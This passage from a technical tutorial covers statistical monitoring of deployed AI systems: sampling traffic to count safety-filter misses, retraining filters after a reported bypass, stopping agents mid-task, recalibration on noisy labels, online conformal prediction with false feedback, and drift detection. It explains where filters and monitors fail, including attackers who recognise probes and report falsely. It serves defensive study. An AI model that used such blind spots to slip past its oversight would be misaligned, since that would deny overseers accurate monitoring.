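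The remedy is to review a random sample of the traffic that passed. In the example, 40 of about 995,000 passed requests are harmful, or one in 25,000. If *p* is the share of harmful requests among those that passed, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 requests contains no misses 96% of the time. Finding none shows only that the miss rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, reviewers must read about 3/*p* requests, where *p* is the miss rate, which is 75,000 here. To estimate the number of misses with a standard error of 20%, they must find about 25, which means reading roughly 620,000 requests.

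Sampling some scores more heavily reduces the work. Suppose 20,000 of the passed requests scored just below the threshold and contain 30 of the 40 misses. Reviewing a random tenth of them finds about three misses, and each stands for ten. In general,

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of reviewing that request), over the misses found

The other 975,000 requests still need some random review, because a filter can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore separately counts mistakes made with over 90% confidence. A sample taken only from near the threshold would include none of these mistakes.

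If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 75,000 requests produces about 75 false discoveries and three real ones. Someone should recheck every apparent miss before adding it to the training data.

Privacy rules sometimes forbid people from reading the traffic, so Faulkner and colleagues tested whether another model could judge the filter's decisions. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-5.4 detected between 57% and 72% of the wrong decisions, depending on the filter. The filters were wrong on 31% to 42% of the test cases. Wrong decisions should be much rarer in live traffic, so a larger share of GPT-5.4's alarms would be false there. For one filter, GPT-5.4 did no better on seven of the 13 test sets than simply assuming that every decision was right. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question in the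 field.

### Updating a filter after a failure

When someone reports a miss, the developer can use it to improve the filter in four steps:

1. Confirm that the request was harmful and should have been blocked.
2. Generate similar harmful examples, so that the filter learns more than one wording, and similar harmless ones, so that it does not learn to block the whole topic.
3. Retrain the filter on the old and new examples.
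4. Measure the catch rate and false alarms again, on examples that were not in the training data.

In June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its filter should have kept it from finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave a similar warning about a different filter, telling Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company responded to new threats. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches others.

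The loop can also reduce false alarms. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules to allow specific harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In testing, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. A filter that missed more harmful requests would also send fewer. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report what share of it the filter caught.

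Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that by September the company was adding attacks from automated testers to its cybersecurity filter's training data. To recheck false alarms, the company sampled security-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, though more than Opus 5's. Using other models' traffic helps because people may stop asking a strict system the questions it blocks. A separate check on searches for software vulnerabilities used traffic that monitoring probes had picked out, so it could not reveal requests the probes had missed.

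### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent may take dozens of steps, and a checker can score its progress after each one. If a rule stops the agent whenever the score drops below a limit, each step adds another chance of stopping it by mistake. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule stops 64% of the runs that would have succeeded.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the running scores into a rule that limits false alarms over the whole run. The method, which first appeared in December 2025, applies sequential testing, the statistics of checking evidence repeatedly as it arrives. It requires a few hundred finished runs with known outcomes, which it splits into two groups.

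The first group teaches it how strongly a sequence of scores points to failure:

*M* = probability of these scores in a failing run / probability of these scores in a successful run

A simple model estimates *g*, the chance of success given the scores so far. If π is the overall success rate, Bayes' rule gives

*M* = [(1 − *g*) / *g*] × [π / (1 − π)]

For example, if 60% of runs succeed overall but the chance of success given the scores so far is 20%, *M* is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, meaning these scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

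The method uses the second group to set the threshold. It records the highest value that *M* reached in each of the group's successful runs, then chooses a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. In live use, it stops an agent as soon as *M* crosses the threshold. Because the threshold is based on the peaks of whole runs, it already accounts for checking *M* repeatedly.

The second group might be unrepresentative by chance, so the method sets the threshold slightly higher than the peaks alone suggest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is then at most α, and the overall rate is at most α + δ. This requires at least

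*n* = log δ / log(1 − α)

successful runs in the second group. Sadhuka and colleagues divide the total allowance so that α gets nine tenths of it. A limit of 10% then needs 49 successful runs, and a limit of 5% needs 116. With fewer, the method never stops an agent.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they compared three rules with the limit set at 40%:

| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
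| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when the checker's raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold set from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The raw score exceeded the limit. Of the two rules that stayed within it, E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the other, so the ratio *M* is much more informative than the latest score alone. On a set of maths problems, E-valuator cut token use to 84% of the original, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because it also stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

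The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it assumes that live runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new version of the agent or a new kind of task therefore requires new runs with known outcomes. The share of stops that are correct also depends on how often the agent fails. If 90% of an agent's runs would succeed, then at the HotpotQA rates, 279 good runs and 78 bad ones would be stopped out of every 1,000. Only 22% of those stops would be correct, so pausing the agent and asking a person makes more sense than abandoning the task.

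## Keeping stated confidence accurate as conditions change

The filters and stopping rules in the previous section need confidence scores that match how often the system is right, and the match weakens when users, tasks or the model change. Developers usually correct this by recalibrating. They collect recent cases with known outcomes, measure how often the system was right at each level of stated confidence, and fit a curve that converts stated confidence into measured accuracy. If the system was right 90% of the time when it stated 95% confidence, the curve turns 95% into 90%.

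Besides adjusting the temperature, a developer can use Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve, or histogram binning, which divides the scores into bands and replaces each score with the outcome's observed frequency in that band. All three methods assume the labels are correct, but a label can be wrong or record an outcome that treatment has changed.

### Recalibrating on noisy labels

Suppose a checker reverses each label at random with probability *p*. If the system is really right in a share *m* of the cases in a band, the approval-rate identity from the first section, with FPR = *p* and J = 1 − 2*p*, gives the share labelled "good":

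observed frequency = *p* + (1 − 2*p*) × *m*

Suppose a system gives a set of answers with 90% confidence, and 90% of them are right. If 10% of the feedback labels are flipped at random, only 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82% of the answers will appear to be right. Recalibrating on those labels therefore lowers the stated confidence from 90%, which was accurate, to 82%.

| True frequency | Recalibrated with 10% flips | Recalibrated with 20% flips |
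| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99% | 89% | 79% |

Flipped labels pull every recalibrated score towards 50%. If 10% of labels are flipped, no score can exceed 90% except through sampling error, however many labels the developer collects. A company that lets its assistant answer on its own only when its confidence is above 92% would then send every question to a person.

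Inverting the identity corrects the calibration curve, so an observed frequency of 0.82 becomes (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that label noise distorts only the observed frequencies, not the stated confidence. A developer therefore needs to know the average noise rate in each confidence band, but not which labels are wrong.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tested recalibration with and without this correction. They trained ordinary classifiers on four public datasets, then recalibrated them with labels from two to four simulated annotators whose error rates differed. The table gives the histogram binning results as the average gap between stated and actual frequency, in percentage points, measured against the original labels.

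| Dataset | Before | Recalibrated on noisy labels | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Across all four datasets and three kinds of curve, recalibration made calibration worse in 11 of 12 comparisons without the correction and better in 11 of 12 with it.

Hanada and Futami then used photos labelled by real people. Recalibrating on the annotators' votes cut the error measured against those votes from 2.8 to 0.5 points but increased it against the reference labels. The corrected version raised the error against the votes to 4.3 points but reduced it against the reference labels. A developer who checked both versions on more votes from the same annotators would have chosen the wrong one.

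To apply the correction, a developer needs to know the annotators' error rates. With three or more annotators, the developer can estimate these from the pattern of agreement, without any true labels, but only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. Kohli's nine judges were far from independent, and together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The correction also assumes the same error rate at every score. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels overall but only 2% in a band of easy cases where the system is right 90% of the time. The observed frequency in that band is 88.4%, and the correction raises it to an overconfident 98%.

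*LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own score. This reduces the influence of stray labeling errors, but a label that contradicts a confident score may also be evidence that the model is wrong. A second version switches to a more cautious setting when contradictions are common.

Label noise can distort a model's stated confidence more than it reduces accuracy. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to answer routing and triage questions about messages. With 10% of the labels replaced at random, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but average confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy. At 40%, accuracy fell by 8.7 points and average confidence was 24.3 points below accuracy. They fitted both the weights and the temperature to the corrupted labels, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects,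 and they ran each noise level only once.

### Online conformal prediction

A recalibration curve describes the period its labels came from, so a developer has to keep refitting it as conditions change. *Online conformal prediction* instead makes a small adjustment after every outcome. The system outputs a set of answers, and the developer chooses how often the set may leave out the true answer, a rate α such as 10%. In the rest of this section, a *miss* is a set that leaves out the true answer and a *hit* is a set that contains it.

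Suppose the support assistant is classifying a message by topic and gives billing a probability of 70%, refunds 20%, delivery 7% and passwords 3%. Each answer's score is one minus its probability, so the scores are 0.3, 0.8, 0.93 and 0.97. The set contains every answer whose score is at most a threshold, *q*. With *q* = 0.85, the set contains billing and refunds. A higher threshold could add more answers.

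After each outcome, the threshold changes by

new *q* = old *q* + η × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η is the step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold stays level only if hits outnumber misses nine to one. Gibbs and Candès introduced the method in 2021. The threshold version here follows *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026).

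Adding up all the steps over *T* rounds gives

final *q* − first *q* = η × (number of misses − α × *T*)

If all scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold cannot go far outside that range. Above B, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the threshold falls. Below 0, the set is empty and must miss, so the threshold rises. The left side of the equation is therefore never larger than B + η in either direction, which gives the long-run guarantee:

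|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η) / (η × *T*)

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.21 after 10,000. These bounds hold even if conditions change or the model is inaccurate, although a poor model needs larger sets.

### When the reports are false

The argument does assume that every reported hit or miss is true. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, worked out what happens when some reports are false. Let *F* be the number of false misses, where the set contained the true answer but the report was a miss. Let *H* be the number of false hits, where the set left out the true answer but the report was a hit. Their bound has three terms:

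|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η)/(η × *T*) + |*F* − *H*|/*T* + max(α × *H*, (1 − α) × *F*)/*T*

The first term is the original guarantee, and it shrinks over time. The second is the imbalance between the two kinds of false report. The third covers the worst case, in which false reports push the threshold far outside its normal range.

The imbalance matters most because it shifts the miss rate directly. Adding up the steps as before, but with the false reports included, gives an exact equation:

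miss rate = α − (*F* − *H*)/*T* + (final *q* − first *q*)/(η × *T*)

As long as the threshold stays in its range, the last part shrinks toward zero, and the miss rate ends up below the target by exactly the surplus of false misses over the other kind of false report. If the two kinds are equally common, they cancel out, however many there are.

Random errors are not balanced in this way. When hits outnumber misses nine to one, reversing each report with the same probability produces nine false misses for every false hit, so the threshold keeps rising in response to misses that never happened.

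The long-run result follows from the update rule, which drives the *reported* miss rate to α. If *m* is the true miss rate and *p* the chance that a report is reversed, the reported rate is *p* + (1 − 2*p*) × *m*. Setting this equal to α gives

*m* = (α − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

| Reports reversed | True miss rate when the target is 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 8% | 2.4% |
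| 10% | 0% |

If 5% of reports are reversed, 10,000 rounds produce about 472 hits reported as misses and 28 misses reported as hits. The difference of 444, or 4.4% of rounds, is the gap between the reported miss rate of 10% and the true rate of 5.6%. If 10% of reports are reversed, the system can settle only by never missing, so its sets become too wide to be useful. Above 10%, false reports of misses alone exceed the target, and the threshold rises without limit.

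Polite users cause the opposite problem. If they report half of all misses as hits and make no other mistakes, the reported miss rate is half the true rate, so the system settles at a true miss rate of 20%. The company can't detect this from its log, which still shows 10%, as it does in every row of the table, because the update rule steers the reported rate to the target whatever the true rate is.

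As in Ni and Lai's bound, the effect of a fixed number of lies shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A surplus of 100 false hits raises the miss rate by one percentage point over 10,000 rounds but by only a tenth of a point over 100,000.

### Filtering and active compensation

Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. One, filtering, replaces any report that the threshold's value proves false with the known outcome. If the threshold is at or above B, the set contains every answer, so a reported miss must be wrong. If it is below 0, the set is empty, so a reported hit must be wrong. Filtering removes the third term of the bound and stops the threshold from drifting without limit. False reports still do harm while the threshold is between 0 and B. For random flips, the part of the bound due to noise falls from about 2*p* to at most *p*.

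Active compensation adds a correction inside the range. For random flips it amounts to replacing each report (1 for a miss, 0 for a hit) with

corrected report = (report − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

Like the corrected loss in training, the corrected reports are right on average, so the miss rate returns to α.

To estimate *p*, the system uses some rounds as probes, in which it outputs either every possible answer or none. The true result is then certain, so any report that contradicts it is false. Nine tenths of the probes contain every answer and one tenth contain none, which keeps the miss rate during probing at 10%.

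Wang and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100, using 10,000 photos from 100 classes, a target miss rate of 10% and randomly reversed reports. Under the standard method, the share of hits rose from the intended 90% to nearly 100%, and the sets grew to include almost every class. Filtering made the sets much smaller but still gave too few misses. Active compensation used the first 50 rounds as probes and then stayed close to the target, performing almost the same as when it was given the true flip rate. It worked at every flip rate they tried, though results varied more between runs as the rate approached 50%.

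The same approach can handle errors that come in long runs, such as those from a faulty sensor. In a second experiment, half of all reports were false, so on average they contained no information. But runs of true or false reports averaged about 200 rounds, and a single probe showed whether the current reports were true or false. Frequent probing kept the miss rate close to the target, though too much of it made the sets larger. When probes were too rare, the system relied on outdated information.

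Probes are harder to use with people. A customer who receives an empty list, or a list of every possible answer, gets no help. Also, the estimate of *p* is right only if people make mistakes as often during probes as at other times. Someone who sometimes overlooks the right answer in a short list is unlikely to claim that a list of all the answers lacks it, so the estimate will be too low. An attacker can recognise a probe and report truthfully until it is over. Having experts check a sample of ordinary rounds avoids these problems but takes more work.

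### Using a known noise rate

An earlier method needs no probes, but the developer has to supply the noise rate. In the setting of Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, the system sees a label for each case instead of a report of a hit or a miss. With probability ε, a label drawn at random from all K classes replaces the true one. A random label falls outside the set with probability 1 − size/K, where "size" is the number of answers in the set, so

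reported miss rate = (1 − ε) × *m* + ε × (1 − size/K)

The method subtracts the second part from each report and divides by 1 − ε. Xi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with a 10% target and a fixed step size. The gap is the distance between the actual miss rate and the target, in points:

| Labels replaced | Gap, standard method | Gap, corrected | Average set size, standard method | Average set size, corrected |
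| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.9 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 0.3 | 21.8 | 8.8 |
| 15% | 8.0 | 0.5 | 37.0 | 9.4 |

For the first row, with 5% noise and an average of 11.9 answers per set, the formula predicts a gap of 4.1 points, close to the measured 3.9. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correction cut the average set size from 171 answers to 13 in a test with 15% noise and a shrinking step size.

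The correction depends on knowing the noise rate. In the simpler case of reversed reports, suppose the true noise rate is 5% and the target miss rate is 10%. A developer who assumes 2% noise ends up with a miss rate of 7.3%, and one who assumes 8% ends up with 12.7%, so overestimating the noise makes the system miss more often than intended. Xi and colleagues found that the correction also helped when they estimated the noise rate from data.

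Real annotators also tend to confuse similar classes instead of choosing at random. Their wrong labels often fall inside the set, and the method then subtracts too much. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the average set contains 9 of 100 classes. The method corrects for 91% of the wrong labels falling outside the set. If only half of them do, the true miss rate settles at about 14.6% instead of 10%. Active compensation avoids this assumption because it works with reports of hits and misses, but it relies on those reports being reversed at random or in long runs.

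### What the long-run average hides

Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all rounds. A system could meet a 10% error target exactly by outputting every possible answer for nine rounds, outputting none in the tenth, and repeating this forever.

The standard method has a milder version of this fault. With the step size used above, it keeps the number of misses within 21 of the target, however many rounds pass. With ideal sets, each having exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses in *T* rounds would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × *T*), which is 30 for 10,000 rounds and 300 for a million. To stay within 21, the method therefore has to widen its sets after an unlucky streak and narrow them after a lucky one, even if nothing has changed. Gui and colleagues proved that a different algorithm avoids this problem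 if the developer accepts a long-run error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* instead of 1/*T*.

An average miss rate can also hide a long period of frequent misses. If a system never misses in 9,000 rounds and always misses in the next 1,000, its overall miss rate is 10%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the largest gap between the miss rate and the target in any 100 or 250 consecutive rounds.

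Failures can also be concentrated in one group of users. Suppose 90% of messages are in English, and sets miss 5% of the time for those messages and 55% of the time for messages in other languages. The overall miss rate is again 10%. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee the target rate for every possible input without assumptions about the data. A developer therefore has to choose which groups to protect.

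The simplest protection is a separate threshold for each group, but small groups provide little data. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's prediction, the range fitted to one rare subgroup shrank to a fifth of the general width and missed the patients it was meant to cover. The study's remedy is to keep the general range as a minimum and widen it only for groups that need more. Separate thresholds also don't correct bad feedback. If users in one group report half of their misses as hits, a threshold meant to give a 10% miss rate will settle at 20%.

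A stricter standard in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires a miss rate close to the target in every chosen group and at every threshold value. This rules out alternating between full and empty sets, because full sets never miss and empty ones always do.

Late feedback weakens the guarantee further. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for outcomes that arrive at most *d* rounds late:

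|miss rate − α| ≤ B/(η × *T*) + (*d* + 1)/*T*

With the same B and η as before and delays of up to 100 rounds, the bound is 12.1 points after 1,000 rounds, which is more than the 10% target. After 100,000 rounds it is 0.12 points.

A hospital may also lack the staff to follow every patient until the outcome is known. If it drops the oldest cases to make room for new ones, it learns mostly about outcomes that arrive quickly. Wang and Simeone instead choose cases at random, follow each until its outcome arrives, and divide the result by the chance of following that case. In an image-classification test with delays of up to 100 rounds, following at most four cases at a time controlled the error about as well as following all of them, though the prediction sets were larger.

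How much a delay matters depends on how fast conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors still help to predict new ones. A ten-round delay is long if past errors stop being informative within a few rounds, but short if they remain informative for a hundred. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well when errors drifted gradually, but less well when the system switched between distinct conditions.

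## Detecting decline when true outcomes arrive late or not at all

The methods in the previous section learn from outcomes, but some outcomes take months to arrive. A bank finds out whether a loan was good when the borrower repays or defaults, and by then its model has approved thousands more. In the meantime, the model may get worse because of *drift*, a change after deployment in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes.

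The support assistant could face either kind of change. If the company starts selling abroad, customers ask new questions, so the inputs change. If the company extends its refund limit from 14 days to 30, customers ask the same questions but the right answers change. Researchers call this second kind *concept drift*, and it is much harder to detect because the inputs look the same.

Developers use four main kinds of monitor, and only the last one in the table needs outcomes:

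| Monitor | What goes in | What triggers an alarm | Declines it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input comparison | Recent inputs and older ones | The two sets differ by more than a limit | The same inputs now have different right answers |
| Confidence estimate | The model's stated confidence | Estimated accuracy falls below a limit | The model is confidently wrong |
| Disagreement | Several models' answers to the same recent inputs | The models disagree more than they used to | All the models make the same mistake |
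| Labelled sample | Recent cases with known outcomes | The failure rate exceeds a limit | The decline is small, rare, or newer than the latest outcomes |

### Changed inputs and changed accuracy

A common way to compare inputs is the population stability index (PSI). The developer sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's share now with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum over groups of (share now − share before) × log(share now / share before)

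Suppose 50% of the assistant's questions used to be about billing, 30% about delivery and 20% about passwords, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The population stability index for this change is 0.24. Banks often treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, though *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that nobody has established the error rates of this rule. The change would set off an alarm, but the assistant's overall accuracy stays the same if it answers all three topics equally well, and rises if it is best at passwords.

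Nguyen, Shui and colleagues found a harmless shift of this kind in real hospital records (*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, 2025). They trained a model on pre-2018 data to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, yet several standard monitors raised more alarms than they should have. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, performance fell clearly and every monitor they tried raised an alarm.

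The opposite failure, in which a model gets worse while its inputs look the same, is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulation from a survey of technology workers about mental health. A model used 22 survey answers to predict whether a worker had sought treatment, and it relied heavily on whether the worker's mental health interfered with work. They weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps until it was half as strong, as if more workers were treating themselves. The distribution of every input stayed the same, but precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, fell from 78% to 69%, with a low of 64% along the way.

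None of the three input monitors gave a useful warning. One never raised an alert. Another, which raised an alert if any of the 22 inputs seemed to have changed, did so at 14 of the 21 points tested, although no input had changed. A developer who got that many alerts would soon stop reading them. Lafrance and colleagues designed the drift to be invisible in the inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how often real drift is invisible in this way.

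### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a developer can estimate accuracy without outcomes. Suppose a model was 90% accurate on labelled cases, with an average confidence of 94%. This week its average confidence is 89%. The simplest method uses that 89% as the accuracy estimate. A second method subtracts the earlier 4-point gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives 85%. A third finds the confidence level that 90% of the labelled cases exceeded, and estimates accuracy as the share of this week's cases that exceed it.

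All three confidence methods fail when a model's accuracy drops without its confidence falling. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a model that classified American yearbook portraits by gender and was trained on photos taken between 1930 and 1934. The model's accuracy held up until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. None of the three methods detected the drop, which probably happened because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's hairstyles around 1930.

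The method that did detect it relies on the change being gradual. A portrait from 1980 looks little like one from 1935 but a lot like one from 1979. The method therefore matches each new case with similar cases from the period just before, and follows those matches back one period at a time until it reaches labelled data. It then compares the model's answers with the labels it finds there. When researchers rotated handwritten digits by 180 degrees in 20 steps, the matching method's accuracy estimates were off by 10 points on average, while those of the three confidence methods were off by 48 to 52. On milder changes to photographs, such as blur and brightness, its error was only slightly smaller than that of the best confidence method (5.4 points against 6.6).

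Each step can add some error, so the estimate becomes less reliable the further it gets from the labelled data. Koebler and colleagues use conflicting matches as a warning. If a new case traces back to some cases labelled "good" and others labelled "bad", its borrowed label is doubtful. When the average doubt passes a limit, people label half of the current cases, starting with the most doubtful. The table gives the ranges over three artificial datasets and three types of model, each followed for 100 steps:

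| Cases that people label | Labelling rounds | Average error of the accuracy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 4–30 points |
| Random ones | 22–35 | 1.6–3.4 points |
| Those where the model probably does worst | 19–35 | 1.9–4.6 points |
| Those with the most conflicting matches | 10–15 | 1.6–2.7 points |

Labelling the most doubtful cases saves rounds partly by design, because it directly lowers the number that triggers the next round. But the estimates were also about as accurate as with the other strategies, so the labels that people no longer had to provide were unnecessary. The difference from the top row is larger, since estimates made without any new labels could be 30 points off. A sudden change breaks the method's central assumption. For example, if the refund limit changes overnight, yesterday's questions look just like today's but supply the wrong labels.

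### Disagreement between models

Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M to react to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. It trains a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Sampling repeatedly from that range produces many sets of predictions, which mostly agree with the model's main answer on familiar inputs but vary more on unfamiliar ones.

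Before deployment, the developer takes many batches of familiar cases and records how often the most dissenting set of predictions differs from the main set in each batch. In use, D3M calculates the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the recorded rates. It needs neither labels nor the original training data, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records on the device.

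These are the shares of harmful shifts that D3M detected, depending on the size of the batch:

| Test | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photos from a newer collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied so much between runs that the fall from 38% to 25% is probably due to chance. An older method, Detectron, did better on that test (57% with 20 cases and 82% with 50), but it needs the training data and must train more models while the system is in use.

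D3M's mathematical guarantee assumes that the right answer to a given input has not changed, so it covers new kinds of patients but not a new treatment that changes who survives. Disagreement between models also fails as a warning sign when they make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

### Waiting for labels

A labelled sample is the only monitor in the table that can detect concept drift without assuming anything about its form, but waiting for labels delays the alarm. In their simulation, Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 predictions a day and an alarm when precision drops by more than 5 points. The alarm came about 10 days after the drift began when labels were immediate, and after 17 days when they were a week late.

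The reported simulation ended after about five weeks, so the alarm never came when outcomes were delayed by a month or a year. Had it run longer, the same data would have set off the alarm after roughly 40 days and 375 days. By then, at 300 predictions a day, the deteriorating model would have made about 12,000 predictions with the month's delay and more than 110,000 with the year's.

Their own proposal is to look for weak points before deployment. In the simulation, precision fell below 70% once the link between interference and treatment had weakened by about a third (95% interval 21% to 44%). Weakening four other important links by up to half never pushed precision below 70% for long. A developer who knows this can spend a small labelling budget on checking the first link. The approach depends on someone thinking of the right scenario.

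Some evidence also arrives before the final outcome. If customers usually report 60% of card fraud within a week, 30 reports after one week suggest about 50 frauds in total. This works until the reporting pattern changes. If customers start reporting only 40% within a week, 30 reports suggest about 75 frauds.

Solozobov sorts such proxy evidence for fraud and credit decisions into seven kinds and rates how well each one covers the two kinds of drift:

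| Evidence | Changed inputs | Concept drift | Tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of the model's scores | Strong | None | Yes |
| Distribution of the inputs | Strong | None | Yes |
| The model's uncertainty | Moderate | Weak | Yes |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Complaints, overrides and manual reviews | Weak | Moderate | No |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Weak | Moderate | No |
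| Substitute labels, such as alerts from card networks | Moderate | Moderate | No |

The ratings are Solozobov's judgment. The test used 182 days of online card transactions, 590,540 in all, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and then altered the later data. Combining the first three kinds of evidence detected altered inputs in every 30-day period, but never detected changes to which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs stayed the same. No method that uses only the inputs and the model's own scores could have done so. The experiment left out the four kinds of evidence most likely to help, so it provides little evidence of how well a bank could do with all seven.

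Solozobov also turns the age and coverage of the evidence into a score from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 means too little evidence to support a decision. After 60 days without new labels, the score was 0.42 even when nothing had drifted, and 0.24 with concept drift. Each company would have to choose its own weights and cut-offs, but the general idea is sensible, because two months without an alarm is not evidence that the model is fine if no outcomes came in during that time.

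### Repeated checks and the betting account

D3M's limit of 10% false alarms applies to each batch. At that rate, a hospital that checks one batch a day has a 96% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, if the batches are independent. Checking many inputs at once also makes a false alarm more likely. Lafrance and colleagues ran a standard test on each of the 22 inputs, with a 5% false-alarm rate per input, and at 9 of 21 points at least one input appeared to have changed. Making each test stricter helps only if the developer knows in advance how many tests there will be, which isn't possible when monitoring has no planned end.

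*Sequential tests* solve this problem. One way to build such a test is to imagine a betting account. Suppose the company allows its assistant a failure rate of 10%. The account starts with $1 and bets, before each outcome, that the assistant will fail. After a failure, the account grows by 90%. After a success, it shrinks by 10%. In general,

new balance = old balance × [1 + λ × (failure − allowed rate)]

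where "failure" is 1 or 0 and λ is the size of the bet, here 1. If the assistant fails exactly 10% of the time, the balance is multiplied on average by 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the assistant fails less often, the account loses money on average. The account grows steadily only if the assistant fails more often than the company allows.

The alarm goes off when the balance reaches $20. Nobody can expect to make money on fair bets, whenever they stop. If a gambler who started with $1 and stopped at $20 got there more than one time in 20, their average final balance would be more than $1, because the balance can never go below zero. So if the failure rate never exceeds 10%, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 5%, however long the company watches. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

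How fast the alarm comes depends on how bad things are:

| True failure rate | Typical number of outcomes before the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 10% or less | Probably never |
| 15% | About 450 |
| 20% | About 70 |
| 30% | About 25 |

After a long period of good performance, the account reacts slowly to a decline. After 100 outcomes with a 5% failure rate, the balance has typically fallen to about a tenth of a cent, and if the failure rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 220 outcomes to go off instead of 70. The company could open a new $1 account every month, but each one adds its own 5% risk of a false alarm unless the accounts share one allowance for false alarms.

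E-valuator, which stops single agent runs, applies the same statistics.

### When the labels are wrong

The account counts *reported* failures. With a checker that makes mistakes, the identity from the first section gives

reported failure rate = (1 − TPR) + J × true failure rate

A company that sets its account to 10% may therefore be testing a quite different level:

| Feedback | Reports when 10% truly fail | True failure rate that a limit of 10% really tests |
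| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of verdicts reversed at random | 14% | 5.6% |
| The 90/20 checker | 17% | 0% |
| Half of all failures go unreported | 5% | 20% |

With the 90/20 checker, the account would grow even if only a few outputs in a thousand were bad, because the checker rejects 10% of the good ones. With polite users, the failure rate could nearly double from 10% without setting off the alarm. In both cases the guarantee still holds, but it covers the reports rather than the true outcomes.

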